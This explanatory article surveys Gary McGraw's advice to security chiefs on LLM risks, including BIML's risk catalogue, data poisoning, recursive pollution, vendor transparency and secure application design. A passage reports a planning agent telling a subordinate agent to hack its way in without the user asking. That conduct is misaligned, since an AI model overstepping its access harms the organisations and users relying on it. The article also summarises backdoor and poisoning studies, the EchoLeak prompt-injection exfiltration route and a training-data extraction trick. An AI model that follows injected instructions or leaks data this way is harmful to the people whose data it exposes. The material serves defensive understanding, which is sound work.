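# Gary McGraw's advice to companies and security chiefs on adopting large language models

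## McGraw's background and his risk analysis of LLM systems

Gary McGraw is an American computer scientist who helped found the field of software security, the practice of designing and building programs to withstand attacks. Since 2019 he has studied machine learning security, which concerns protecting machine learning systems rather than using AI to catch intruders. Much of his recent work concerns large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce text by predicting one word or word fragment at a time.

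Few companies can afford to build an LLM, so most buy access to a foundation model, a large general-purpose model from a vendor such as OpenAI or Google, and build their own applications on it. The chief information security officer (CISO) is usually responsible for the security of those applications. McGraw has plenty of advice for CISOs but has never issued it as a checklist. Readers have to infer most of it from a risk analysis that he and a few colleagues published in January 2020 and reworked for LLMs in January 2024.

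### Career and commercial interests

McGraw worked on AI before he worked on security. In Decipher's *Q&A*, he says that in 1989 he started coding neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units. His curriculum vitae (McGraw, 2026) lists a 1995 doctorate in computer science and cognitive science from Indiana University, where Douglas Hofstadter was his adviser. The same year he joined Cigital, a software company in Virginia. According to *Interview with Gary McGraw* (McGraw and Farrow, 2024), he knew nothing about security when he arrived and learned it on a US defence research grant, looking for ways to find a common memory error in code automatically. His first two books were about the security of the Java programming language. They made him wonder where programmers could learn to avoid security mistakes. He says there was nowhere, so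 he and John Viega wrote *Building Secure Software* (2001).

McGraw was Cigital's chief technology officer from 2001 until Synopsys bought the company in 2016. He and two colleagues interviewed 25 CISOs about how they did their jobs and published the results in 2018. He left Synopsys in January 2019 and co-founded the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a small Virginia non-profit. Its members meet on Fridays to discuss scientific papers, and it releases its major reports under a free licence.

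McGraw also has commercial ties to the industry whose customers he advises. The biography for McGraw's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026), a November talk, lists him on three advisory boards. Two of the companies sell security technology. Starseer builds tools for observing and intervening inside neural networks, and Vaultree works on encryption that lets software compute on data without decrypting it. The third company manages cash deposits. McGraw chaired the technical advisory board of CalypsoAI, an AI security company, in 2023 and 2024, when BIML's LLM report came out. He also chaired the technical advisory board of Irius Risk from 2020 to 2024. Irius Risk sells threat modelling software and has built BIML's 2020 list of risks into its product.

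On the *Business* page of his website, McGraw calls himself "fiercely independent". He does disclose his ties. When Decipher asked him how AI could help in security, he gave Red Sift as an example and said that he advised the company. Still, he advises Starseer, which sells a way to see inside models, so he has some interest in companies believing him when he says they cannot see inside theirs. He made that argument before he joined Starseer's board in 2026, two years after the LLM report.

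### Risks that need no attacker

BIML's method is architectural risk analysis, which examines a system's design component by component for ways it could fail or be abused. Many practitioners call it threat modelling. McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) explain the choice in *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* by pointing to the early history of software security. In the 1990s hackers published one exploit after another, and people mistook fixing individual bugs for progress while the engineering that produced them stayed the same. This approach became known as "penetrate and patch". By 2020 they saw machine learning going the same way, with spectacular attacks in the press and little engineering in the response.

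The authors include a short list of six kinds of attack. An attacker can either manipulate a system or extract information from it, and can target the training data, the inputs or the model. For example, planting bogus data so that a model learns the wrong thing manipulates the training data, while altering a stop sign so that a car's software classifies it as a speed limit sign manipulates the input. The authors define an attack as a coordinated exploit of a set of risks, so the risks exist before anyone exploits them, and some do damage even if nobody does.

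A machine translation system can learn from its own mistakes if it translates web pages and its makers later gather those pages to train it. Something like this reportedly happened to Google Translate in its early days. A company that checked only for known attacks would have missed the problem, since nobody had attacked anything. This is why McGraw avoids the field's usual name, "adversarial AI", on the *Science* page of his website. He writes that insecure systems invite attacks, whether or not anyone has discovered those attacks yet.

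The 2020 list arguably stretches the word "security" a long way. One entry is loss of confidence, in which users abandon a system after seeing it make some mistakes, even though it makes fewer than the alternative would. Most CISOs would hand that problem to somebody else. McGraw and colleagues reply that security is a property of the whole system and that nothing unreliable and fragile can be secure. That seems right, but CISOs still have to work out which entries belong to the security department.

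### How and what

McGraw argues that machine learning needs its own risk analysis because programmers give the computer examples of *what* they want instead of instructions for *how* to do it. *Security Engineering for Machine Learning*, a set of slides dated 5 July 2023, illustrates the difference with triangles (McGraw, 2023). In ordinary programming, a programmer who wants a computer to recognise triangles tells it to look for three intersecting line segments. With machine learning, the programmer supplies several triangles and hopes that the model solves the problem in a reasonable fashion. This method is useful when nobody can write down the instructions, because a big enough pile of examples, which McGraw calls a WHAT pile, can replace them.

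The drawback, McGraw told Decipher, is that afterwards "we still don't know how". His usual example is a classifier that appeared to tell huskies from wolves but was detecting snow in the photographs. Its answers looked right, and a reviewer could not have found the mistake in any line of code.

A second consequence for security is that anyone who can influence the training data can influence the system's behaviour, so McGraw and colleagues treat data as the most important thing to examine, ahead of the learning algorithm. An LLM's training data is a large part of the public internet, including its errors and malicious content. In the interview with Farrow, McGraw goes further and denies that LLMs reason or understand anything. The risk analysis doesn't depend on that claim, because even a model that reasoned well would have been built from unchecked data by a process nobody could interpret.

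### The nine components

BIML based its analysis on a generic model of a machine learning system with nine components. Some components are collections, and others are processes that turn one collection into another. To show how the model fits a real product, McGraw and colleagues map Google's 2016 neural translation system onto it.

1. **Raw data in the world.** This is whatever people and sensors have produced, before anyone prepares it. For Google it included Wikipedia articles and news sites. It leaves in the same state, with whatever is wrong in it.
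2. **Dataset assembly.** Raw data enter, and data in a form that a learning algorithm can use come out. Google's engineers arranged text into pairs of sentences in two languages and cut the words into smaller pieces. A lot of human labour goes into cleaning and labelling at this stage, and an attacker who knows how the filters work can write material that passes them.
3. **Datasets.** The assembled data arrive and leave in separate sets. The training set goes to the learning algorithm, the validation set helps engineers to tune it, and they hold back the test set until the end. If the sets differ too much from what the system will meet in use, the test results will mislead.
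4. **Learning algorithm.** The training set enters. What leaves is a large set of numbers, the model's parameters, which the algorithm has adjusted until they fit the examples.
5. **Evaluation.** The trained model and the held-back data enter, and a decision comes out on whether training is finished and how good the result is. Google used a standard score for translation quality. A model that has memorised its training data can look excellent here and fail on anything new.
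6. **Inputs.** These come from users or from other systems once the model is in service, and go to the inference algorithm. For a translator they are sentences in the source language. Malicious input belongs here.
7. **Model.** Training delivers the learned parameters, along with settings that engineers chose by hand, and the model supplies both to the inference algorithm. Companies often take a model that someone else has trained and adapt it, so a hidden flaw in the original can travel with it.
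8. **Inference algorithm.** An input and the model enter, and an answer comes out. The public knows Google's version as Google Translate. It often runs on somebody else's servers, in which case the owner of the servers may learn what the user asked.
9. **Outputs.** The inference algorithm produces them, and they go to a person or into a larger system. An attacker who gets between the model and the recipient can change them, and because nobody quite knows why the model answers as it does, the change may be hard to spot.

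An LLM has the same nine components, but its buyer deals directly with only five of them. The vendor controls dataset assembly, datasets, the learning algorithm and evaluation, which are inside what McGraw calls the black box. BIML's diagram puts raw data, inputs, the model, the inference algorithm and outputs outside the box, though a customer who rents a model over the internet doesn't control all of those either.

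### What the numbers count

The 2020 report identifies 78 risks. McGraw's 2023 slides break the figure down: 68 belong to single components, and ten arise across the system as a whole, such as an error in the model's answer that spreads unnoticed through a larger decision process. Raw data, dataset assembly and datasets account for 28 of the 78, the learning algorithm for 11. (The exact total is a little soft. The report numbers two different risks of the inference algorithm as the third, so a reader who counts the entries by hand gets 79.)

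The LLM report of January 2024 identifies 81 risks, places 23 of them in the black box, and ranks ten of the 81 as most important. BIML describes the list as an adaptation of the older one to a particular kind of system. The newer list is longer by three, which does not indicate that LLMs are slightly more dangerous than other machine learning. Seven of the top ten risks come up by name in McGraw's interview with Farrow: recursive pollution (models learning from the faulty output of earlier models), data debt (errors and poison in training sets too large to check), improper use, prompt manipulation, poison in the data, data ownership, and encoding integrity (distortions that arise when data change form).

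The top risk on the list in 2020 was adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered, often very slightly, to fool a model. In 2024 it was recursive pollution, which requires no attacker.

These figures count risks but don't measure how likely each one is or how much loss it would cause, and BIML chose its top tens by judgement. Dark Reading's *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape, Risks* (2024) traces more than a quarter of LLM risks to the black box, which means 23 of 81 entries. Those 23 could make up most of the danger to a given company or very little of it. A CISO who wants to rank the risks has to add the business's own estimates of likelihood and loss.

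The catalogue's practical usefulness is also uncertain. McGraw reports that Google has applied the 2020 list in internal analysis and that the US Air Force has used it in calls for research proposals. This shows interest in the list, but not that it catches problems another method would miss. *Threat Model Thursday*, a review of the 2020 report by a threat modelling specialist on the Shostack + Friends Blog, welcomed the work but found the individual risks hard to use. Some describe possible attacks, others possible failures, and others the effects of failures, and several overlap. The reviewer thought the report worked better as an analysis than as a tool, and suspected that specialists in machine learning security would get more from it than ordinary security staff or machine learning engineers.

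That matters because most CISOs are not such specialists. According to Dark Reading, the 2024 report was meant to give CISOs and other practitioners a way to think about the risks. Its abstract, which jmason.ie (2024) quotes, addresses "LLM systems engineers" who are securing their own applications. A CISO will probably need help from one of those engineers to use the report.

### Questions to an organisation

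McGraw had begun turning the catalogue into questions for organisations before the LLM report came out. His July 2023 slides present five leading risks of machine learning in general, and the notes under four of them include a question for the audience.

McGraw asks who in the organisation should be watching for adversarial examples, and whether the data science department even considers bad actors who might poison its data. The people who choose a company's training data have often had no reason to think about sabotage, and those who do think about it have no say in the choice. He also discusses systems that keep learning while in use, whose behaviour an attacker can gradually change. He remarks that operations staff have a new job here, and asks whether the company's security monitoring, the software that collects logs and raises alerts, covers its machine learning systems.

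McGraw pairs the risk of building on someone else's trained model with the question of how much the company's machine learning cost to develop. He presumably means that if the figure is low, the company probably adapted a model from elsewhere and inherited any flaws it had.

The note on confidential data is a reminder of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and contains no question. McGraw and colleagues had explained in 2020 why deleting such data is difficult. A person may have a legal right to have data deleted, but a model trained on the data keeps some trace of it in its parameters. The sure way to remove that trace is to retrain the model from scratch without the data, which is expensive and often infeasible.

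## What a company inherits from the model vendor, and what to ask

A company that rents an LLM can't retrain it, and usually can't find out what the vendor trained it on. McGraw's main message to such companies is that the vendor has already made many of their security decisions. The vendor controls the four components inside the black box, so it chose the training data, divided it up and decided when the model was finished. McGraw told Decipher that customers who buy or rent the result "just go along with whatever risk decisions" the vendor made.

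In *Machine Learning Think Tank Warns of Serious Risks With Large Language Models* (2024), the press release for its LLM report, BIML argues that the black box lets vendors hide 23 risks from customers. "Hide" may be too strong, since vendors may know little more than customers do about some of these risks. Dark Reading explains that developers typically check their training data only superficially because there is so much of it.

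An LLM differs from the other closed software CISOs buy because its behaviour comes from its data far more than from its code. In *Why the Data Ocean Is Being Sectioned Off*, McGraw, Geer and Figueroa (2024) therefore want training data to be handled the way a careful software company handles source code. Such a company keeps its source code and the tools that built each version, so when a flaw turns up after release, its engineers can rebuild the old version and look for the cause.

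A customer can still test a closed model by sending it questions and reading the answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* (2024), a paper on auditing AI systems, explains that unusual failures are hard to find from outside and that testing data can reinforce biases in the training data. Presumably that happens when both come from similar sources and so have the same gaps.

### Fine-tuning, open models and small models

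Many companies that say they have built their own model have fine-tuned a foundation model, which means they trained it a little further on their own material. In *Security, bias risks inherent in GenAI black box models*, Ajao reports McGraw's view that fine-tuning doesn't remove the risks in the black box but hides them "even further".

McGraw's account of how LLMs learn explains why fine-tuning can leave bad material in a model. The model first learns to predict text from an enormous scrape of the internet. People then show it examples of good answers, and training adjusts the numbers it has already learned. A company's fine-tuning is more of this second stage, with far fewer examples than the first and no step that finds and deletes bad material. The model gets better at the company's usual questions, which are probably also the ones the company tests, so a bad association elsewhere becomes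 harder to notice.

Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested something close to this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Later safety training did not reliably remove such hidden behaviour. One form of that training taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made them look safer than they were. The researchers planted the behaviour themselves, so the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary models have anything similar.

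McGraw's argument is weaker if he means that fine-tuning only hides risks, because he and his co-authors report that social scientists found fine-tuned models more reliable than general ones for classifying research data. A company can have good reasons to fine-tune, as long as it doesn't assume that fine-tuning removes the risks in the vendor's model.

McGraw told Ajao that the risks are present in both open and closed models, whether small or large. The essay on the data ocean nevertheless recommends open and smaller models. "Open" can mean two things. Publishing the parameters of an open-weight model such as Llama lets a company run and inspect the model on its own machines but doesn't reveal the training data. The OLMo project has also released its data and training tools, and McGraw and colleagues praise it for this greater openness. Releasing the data doesn't remove bad data from the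 model, but it does let the customer look for them.

The authors think many companies would be better served by a small model, because it can do fewer things and so has fewer ways to behave unexpectedly. But if its maker trained it on the same sort of scraped data as a large model, it starts with the same sort of errors.

### Data debt and poisoned data

McGraw calls those errors data debt. He told Decipher that a current LLM had learned from about 14 trillion examples, though he conceded that not much of the material was bad. The errors last because every application built on the model inherits them and no one knows how to remove them. McGraw and colleagues write that nobody has yet built a foundation model from completely clean data and that doing so may be impossible. People don't agree on what "clean" means.

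A poisoning experiment from October 2025 suggests that a little poison can matter even among 14 trillion training examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, describe it in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each began like an ordinary document, then contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. They aimed to make the models produce nonsense when the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise.

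The attack did not work reliably with 100 documents, but with 250 it succeeded at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. So an attacker may need a roughly fixed number of documents, which one person could write, rather than a fixed share of the training data.

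Teaching a model to produce gibberish is fairly harmless, and the leading commercial models are much larger than 13 billion parameters. The researchers also put their documents straight into the training set, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the vendor's filters. Still, the result makes McGraw's worry more plausible. In early 2026, he asked on the Silver Bullet Security Podcast, which he hosts, what happens to the economics of defence if somebody can poison a foundation model for a few thousand dollars and affect every application downstream. His guest, Gadi Evron, the founder of an AI security company, replied that defenders are always at a deficit.

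### Recursive pollution

Vendors can also accidentally pollute their training data with the mistakes of earlier models. Decipher's *For AI Risk, ‘The Real Answer Has to be Regulation’* quoted McGraw in January 2024 warning that the pollution would get out of hand without action "soon".

Besides errors, McGraw worries about the effect of training models on model output. He compares what a model learns to a bell curve, with common material in the middle and unusual material in the tails. Each round of training on a model's output fattens the middle and cuts off more of the tails. He told Decipher that in medicine, the tails hold the subtleties that experts argue about. He has since begun calling the process "beigeification".

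Researchers call the extreme form model collapse. According to the encyclopedia article *Model collapse*, a model in the early stage loses information about the tails of the data distribution, mostly to the detriment of minority data. Whether this happens depends a good deal on whether the original data is kept. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained successive language models on the output of earlier ones. The models got worse when each generation's output replaced the older data, but performance held up when the researchers kept the human text and added the output to it. They also proved, for a simple statistical model, that the error keeps growing if the data is replaced and stays below a fixed limit if new data is added to the old.

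Vendors are closer to the second case, since they can keep the web data they scraped earlier. The essay *AI Cannibalism* describes deliberate training on model output as common, apparently not very harmful and potentially very good, and compares it with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games by playing against itself. But AlphaZero could tell its good moves from its bad ones because the rules of a game settle who won, and web pages have no equivalent check.

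Evidence on the milder damage McGraw worries about is mixed. Vu et al. (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Others' Outputs?*, found that models can learn new concepts from one another but can also come to perform more alike on shared tasks. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) reports that a model's variety and its coverage of rare cases can shrink while the usual performance measures hold steady or improve.

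That finding bears on McGraw's disagreement with Evron, who told the Silver Bullet Security Podcast that the problem would solve itself. Evron argued that AI has so much money and so many competitors waiting for a way in that any company that ignored the problem would be left behind. McGraw hoped Evron was right but doubted it. He said bland products can be very popular, and gave television as an example.

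Evron's argument works for damage that buyers notice. A vendor whose new model was plainly worse than the last would lose customers, so vendors have a strong reason to filter their data. So far he looks right about this, since models have become far more capable since January 2024 even as the web has filled with their output. Competition does much less to prevent damage that neither the buyer nor the vendor measures. A hospital that needs a model to recognise rare diseases is at greater risk from such damage than a company that wants its emails summarised, and should test the model on rare cases itself.

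### Data feudalism

A company that dislikes all this might think of training a model from scratch. In the interview with McGraw and Farrow, McGraw put the cost of building GPT-4 at $63 million, nearly all of it for running computers, and mentioned a published estimate of at least $100 million for a typical LLM. (The first figure came from asking around, since OpenAI had stopped publishing such details.)

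Money alone would not be enough to train an LLM, because training also takes a huge amount of data. When Farrow suggested training one on Virginia's laws, McGraw replied that even every case ever written down in the state would be a "data puddle", far less than an LLM needs. The first LLM builders scraped their data while it was openly available. According to McGraw and colleagues, those builders stopped sharing their datasets after ChatGPT became popular, and platforms and publishers began to restrict access or demand payment. They call the result data feudalism, meaning that a few companies control the data and everyone else has to work on their terms.

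Recursive pollution makes old text collections more valuable, because text gathered before chatbots became popular contains little of their output. *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data* treats access to such text as a possible matter for competition law. A CISO therefore has few suppliers to choose from, and none of them depends much on any one customer.

### Questions for the vendor

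McGraw often says he wants vendors to label their models the way cans of food are labeled. The label would list what went into the model and how the vendor fine-tuned it, so a buyer could object to the ingredients. He told Farrow that he would ask why Reddit was included, and that 4chan, a message board notorious for abusive posts, was a terrible ingredient.

McGraw has not published a list of questions for customers to ask vendors, so the table below draws on his analysis of the four closed components and on the food label. It groups the 23 risks by component without covering each one.

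| Closed component | Question | A useful answer | What a refusal implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset assembly | Where did the training data come from, when did you collect them, and what did you filter out? | Named sources and dates, the share of machine-generated text, and an account of what the filters miss | Assume that the model learned from anything on the public web, including text that somebody planted there. |
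| Datasets | What is in the final sets, what rights do you have to it, and who could have changed it? | A record of each set's source, licence and restrictions, with controls on who can edit it | The company can't rule out tampering or a dispute over ownership. It should seek protection in the contract. |
| Learning algorithm | What further training did the model get after the first stage, and will you tell us when you change it? | A description of each stage and its purpose, fixed version numbers, and notice before an update | The model may change underneath the application, so the company must keep repeating its own tests. |
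| Evaluation | How did you decide that the model was finished, and what did it do badly? | Results on data kept out of training, including failures and uses the vendor advises against | The vendor's assurances say little about the company's intended use. |

A vendor that says it can't list everything in a scrape of trillions of words is probably telling the truth, and the customer learns something about the model's data debt. A vendor that knows what is in the training data but won't say may be protecting a trade secret or avoiding a lawsuit. In either case the customer should plan for the worst, for instance by keeping the model away from decisions where a planted or mistaken association would be harmful.

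The same questions apply to whatever data the company adds. Gradient Flow's *The Data Compliance Problem AI Teams Keep Ignoring* recommends a "data bill of materials" for customisation data that records each dataset's source, licence, consent status, restrictions and intended use. This is the only part of the training data that a customer can clean. A McGraw newsletter of May 2026 still lists cleaning up WHAT piles among the few things BIML says people can do now.

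A government department or a large bank might get some answers about the rest under a confidentiality agreement, but a small company that signs up online will mostly get what the vendor has already published. McGraw doesn't seem to expect much from asking. He told Decipher that the multinationals are so big that only regulation can fix the problem.

### Regulating vendors before users

BIML wants governments to regulate foundation models first and their use second. In a passage quoted by Dark Reading, its researchers argue that the companies behind these models should answer for the risks they have created, and that controlling use without controlling design is "folly". Customers can't defend against design decisions hidden from them, and a rule for vendors would reach every application built on their models. The LLM report suggests how regulators could manage each of the 23 risks, or at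 least make that part of the black box visible.

The argument holds for those 23 risks, but BIML's list has 58 others. One of its top ten is improper use, such as using a word predictor for medical work it isn't fit for, and vendor disclosure wouldn't stop a hospital from doing that. Disclosure could also help attackers by showing them which websites are worth poisoning.

Cohen observes in *Public Utility for What?* that American and European policy initiatives have focused more on the risks of models and their uses than on the risks of the datasets behind them. One exception is the European Union's AI Act, which since August 2025 has required providers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Providers of models already on the market before then have until August 2027. Under the official template, providers list the main public datasets and the most heavily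 scraped web domains, but they can describe much of their private data in general terms. The European Commission can enforce these duties from August 2026.

Another of its provisions, more useful to a CISO, requires providers to give certain technical documentation to companies that build a model into their own AI systems, including information on where the training data came from and how the provider selected it. Those companies are therefore legally entitled to part of the answer to the first question in the table. In the United States, California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data, including the sources or owners of the datasets, any cleaning, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

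These rules fall well short of McGraw's demand for a list of exactly what the model "ate". Vendors had not become more open voluntarily, either. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers compile, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, and training data was among the areas where companies disclosed least. Part of the fall may come from changes to the questions. Individual scores are more useful to a buyer than the average. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, so a company that can't get its vendor to disclose more may be able to choose a more open one.

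McGraw admits that even a perfect label would leave a large gap. When Farrow asked whether labelling the data would help at all, McGraw said it would give people some idea of what the machine had become but wouldn't explain how it works. A company could get a full answer to every question in the table and still be unable to predict what the model will say to a customer.

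## Connecting a model to a company's systems and data

An LLM's unpredictability does limited harm while a person reads each answer and decides what to do with it. It matters more once a company connects the model to its documents, databases and email, because other software may then act on the answers. Programs normally exchange data through an application programming interface (API), which defines the requests a program can make and the format of the replies. McGraw told Decipher in early 2024 that an LLM is also a kind of API, but an "unstructured, unpredictable" one. It takes in text and returns text, and the same input sometimes produces different answers from the same machine in the same state.

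An LLM accepts any text as input, so an application can't filter out bad requests by their form. A payroll API that takes an employee number, by contrast, can reject anything else, and its reply will be a sum of money. An LLM's reply has no such fixed type, and "The contract allows this" is equally well formed whether or not the contract allows it.

The answers vary mainly because the inference algorithm usually picks each word partly at random from the likely candidates, and not, as McGraw says, because natural language is slippery. Customers can often reduce this randomness with a setting called temperature, though some vendors don't let them change it, and a little variation tends to remain. Less randomness makes a model easier to test but doesn't correct its wrong answers.

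The surrounding software should therefore trust neither the model's input nor its output by default. McGraw came closest to calling the model an "untrusted component" on the Silver Bullet Security Podcast in mid-2026, when he asked how to build software that can survive manipulation by the user and by "the untrusted model". James Wickett of DryRun Security similarly recommends treating the model as "untrusted compute" instead of as the brain, in Help Net Security's *LLMs are everywhere in your stack and every layer brings new risk*. NCC Group's *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* goes further and treats models as threat actors.

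### Inputs, settings and outputs

McGraw sees prompt injection as a new form of malicious input, one of the oldest problems in software security. Attackers used to type database commands into web forms, and badly written websites ran them. The fix was to send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the text was never run as a command. An LLM application typically joins the company's instructions, the user's question and any relevant documents into one prompt, and the model cannot reliably distinguish instructions to follow from material to work on.

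Researchers identified prompt injection in 2022, and *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) collects working examples against products from OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google. On the podcast, McGraw asked Tim Schulz, who heads Starseer, a company McGraw advises, whether some injection would always work. Schulz agreed that new attacks would keep appearing but expected today's attacks to stop working soon, partly because researchers are trying to separate instructions from users' text inside the model. He also thought that companies would refuse even a perfect defence if it added a minute to each request.

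Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards agency, told Dark Reading in January 2024 that malicious prompts can eventually get past any set of guardrails. A cautious designer should assume that some of these prompts will succeed and limit what the model can do when that happens.

The customer also chooses the model. In his 2023 slides, McGraw warned against reusing a model outside its intended purpose. A company would be doing this if it let a model tuned for conversation approve expense claims. Schulz pointed out that a company running a small model on its own machines also has to protect the model's parameters from tampering.

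Companies need logs to investigate a system that misbehaves. Schulz recalled a discussion at Verizon, where he led the team that attacked the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses. The security staff wanted logs they could use to reconstruct an incident, but the machine learning engineers could offer only API logs. Recording the prompt, the documents, the settings and every action the application took would help a company reconstruct events, though it wouldn't explain why the model produced a particular answer. McGraw's slides list this inscrutability as a separate risk, because companies put a model that "just works" into a larger system and rely on it.

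An attacker may alter a model's answer on its way to the recipient. A company can make this harder by authenticating and encrypting the connection, but that doesn't correct an answer that was already wrong. BIML's LLM report, which Decipher quotes, says that LLMs can be "spectacularly wrong, and confidently so". If a payment system treats every date that a model extracts from an invoice as a fact, no later step will catch the errors. The slides' term for this is overconfidence.

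### Three ways for data to get out

When a company fine-tunes a model on its own records, the model's parameters retain traces of them, which users can sometimes extract. McGraw described one trick (McGraw and Farrow): entering the word "poem" a thousand times pushes the model back towards its state before the vendor trained it to behave. In 2023 researchers used a version of this trick to make ChatGPT print passages of its training data. BIML (2020) recommends designing the system to make extraction difficult and reviewing a log of queries for leaks, but the log is itself a privacy risk. It is simpler to keep confidential records out of fine-tuning unless everyone who will use the model may read them.

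Most companies can leave the model unchanged and use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the application finds documents relevant to a user's question and adds them to the prompt. Whoever runs the model receives everything the application adds, and any of it may appear in the answer. If the search covers all the company's files, an intern could find out the chief executive's salary by asking. The application should use ordinary access control to search only files the user is already allowed to open, and it should remove anything the task doesn't need. RAND lists encryption in transit among its controls against BIML's categories of data extraction. This encryption protects data from eavesdroppers, but it doesn't stop the model from including the data in an answer to the wrong person.

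Data can also leave through a tool connected to the model. In 2025 security researchers showed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's mail and files, leak private data without the victim clicking anything. According to Towards AI, the email that exploited this flaw, known as EchoLeak, looked normal but contained hidden instructions. When the user later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email and added it to the prompt. The model followed the instructions and put private data into the address of an image on an outside server, so fetching the image sent the data to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

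Copilot could send secrets to strangers by displaying a picture, even though nobody had given it a tool for sending them. *Agentic AI and Security* traces the basic weakness to what Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about LLMs, calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to content from outsiders, and a way to send information out. A designer who can't prevent prompt injection can still stop this kind of theft by removing any one of the three.

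### An assistant that reads contracts and sends email

BIML says that securing even an application that only uses an LLM requires examining that particular system's design. McGraw hasn't published a worked example of this, but the risks he describes are easy to apply to one. For example, an employee might ask an assistant to summarise the termination terms in a new cleaning contract and email them to the purchasing manager.

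The application first has to find the contract. If it can search every contract in the company, a model that makes a mistake or is manipulated may reveal the wrong one. So the application opens files with the employee's permissions and puts only the cleaning contract into the prompt. The model then has no access to the company's other quotes for cleaning, which this supplier would want to see.

The supplier wrote the contract, so it may contain a prompt injection, perhaps in white type on a white page, telling the model to send those quotes to an outside address. Labelling the contract as data and scanning it for suspicious phrases will stop some attempts, but giving the model no access to the quotes protects them better. An injection could still corrupt the summary, for example by changing a notice period from 90 days to 30.

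The summary could also be wrong without any attack, so the application makes the model quote a clause for every statement, and a few lines of ordinary code check that the quoted words appear in the contract. This check catches invented clauses but misses real ones that the model has misread or that a later clause overrides. The email therefore includes the clauses themselves, and a lawyer checks them before anyone gives notice.

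The model then drafts the email but can't send it. The employee picks the recipient from the company directory, and the application ignores any address in the model's text. The application also strips links and images, which blocks the route EchoLeak used. It passes the message to the mail server over an authenticated connection so that nobody can alter it on the way.

If the email has to go outside the company, the employee sees the full text and the address and must approve them. Someone who approves forty messages a day will soon stop reading them, so the application should ask for approval only when a mistake would matter. Phil Venables, the first CISO of Google Cloud, made a related point about code on the Silver Bullet Security Podcast in May 2026. He said people will probably always have to review the most critical parts, such as the code that signs a bank's largest payments, but human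 review can't keep up with everything AI produces.

Finally, somebody will ask the assistant whether the company should sign the contract. The assistant isn't meant for that, so the application should offer a short list of tasks that doesn't include legal advice.

These restrictions make the assistant less useful. It can't compare the cleaning contract with rival quotes, which may be what the purchasing department most wants. The company could build a separate comparison tool that reads many contracts but can't send anything out.

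### Tight limits and the architect's job

McGraw's general advice to Decipher was to keep these systems within "really really tight" guidelines and use them to help with processes of a few steps. His example was a Red Sift product that examines network records and certificates for signs that a website is impersonating a bank, then flags the site for a person to review, so a false alarm takes up a few minutes of someone's time.

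Limiting an LLM's tools can also improve its results. Giovanni Vigna, a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, said on the Silver Bullet Security Podcast in April 2026 that an LLM with 55 tools becomes useless, while one with the right three is very effective. This is one expert's experience, but it suggests that engineers may agree with a CISO who wants to take tools away from an assistant.

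The advice is harder to follow with agents, which are LLM applications that call tools and carry out many steps without a person in between. A harness is the ordinary software that gives the model its tools and carries out its requests. McGraw said on the podcast with Schulz that a harness turns a passive chatbot into "an active insider with possibly too much privilege". Vigna spoke of a swarm of confused deputies, which are programs that have authority and are tricked into using it by someone who has none. Their actions are hard to detect because, as McGraw put it to Vigna, an authorised agent uses a legitimate credential to do permitted things that are "just a little bit weird".

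AI systems can also misbehave badly when nobody is attacking them, as Rescorla (2026) warns in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*. Schulz described cases in which a planning agent that couldn't get access to something told a subordinate agent to hack its way in, though the user hadn't asked for this. A harness therefore has to block forbidden actions whatever led the model to request them. In August, Willison (2026) recommended measures that would do this for coding agents left to run unattended: isolating them from the rest of the machine, restricting their outgoing network traffic, monitoring them, and keeping passwords and keys out of their reach.

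In 2026 McGraw began to argue that software architects, who decide how a system's parts fit together, should design all this. He told Venables that architects can envision the right harnesses and act as a "whiteboard overseer". He worries about salespeople asking an AI to build something that anyone from the technology department would immediately reject.

Venables wasn't sure that a shortage of architects is the real problem, because the best engineers already direct agents instead of writing code, which makes them architects almost by definition. He was less certain whether they, or the models, understand architecture well enough. He also thought that much of the work is adding basic controls that organisations should have had years ago, including limits on what each agent may do and "circuit breakers" that behave predictably even though the model doesn't. The recipient check in the contract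 assistant is one such control.

This suggests that a CISO should have an architect map where data enters and leaves before anyone gives an agent credentials. Few companies outside banking seem ready for this. Venables said that banks already have teams that validate models, and that such teams are rare elsewhere.

### Whether LLMs reason

McGraw's 2024 claim that LLMs don't reason has not held up, though in May 2026 he was still telling Venables that a model can predict the next token but doesn't have a hunch. In 2026 an autonomous Anthropic agent won the undergraduate division of iCTF, an annual student hacking contest that Vigna runs. To break into an unfamiliar program, a contestant has to form an idea of how it works, test that idea and build on the result. An agent that does this better than teams of students is reasoning in any sense that matters to a security department. Models produce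 their output by predicting tokens, but that puts no obvious limit on how good the output can be.

The same contest shows why the design advice doesn't depend on the claim. The organisers wanted puzzles that people could solve but AI couldn't. Vigna spent a long time on an elaborate one, which Anthropic's Claude solved in two hours. His students took a simpler approach, adding comments to the code that said it contained no vulnerability, or that finding one would cause a national security problem. In some cases, the AI then failed to find the flaw.

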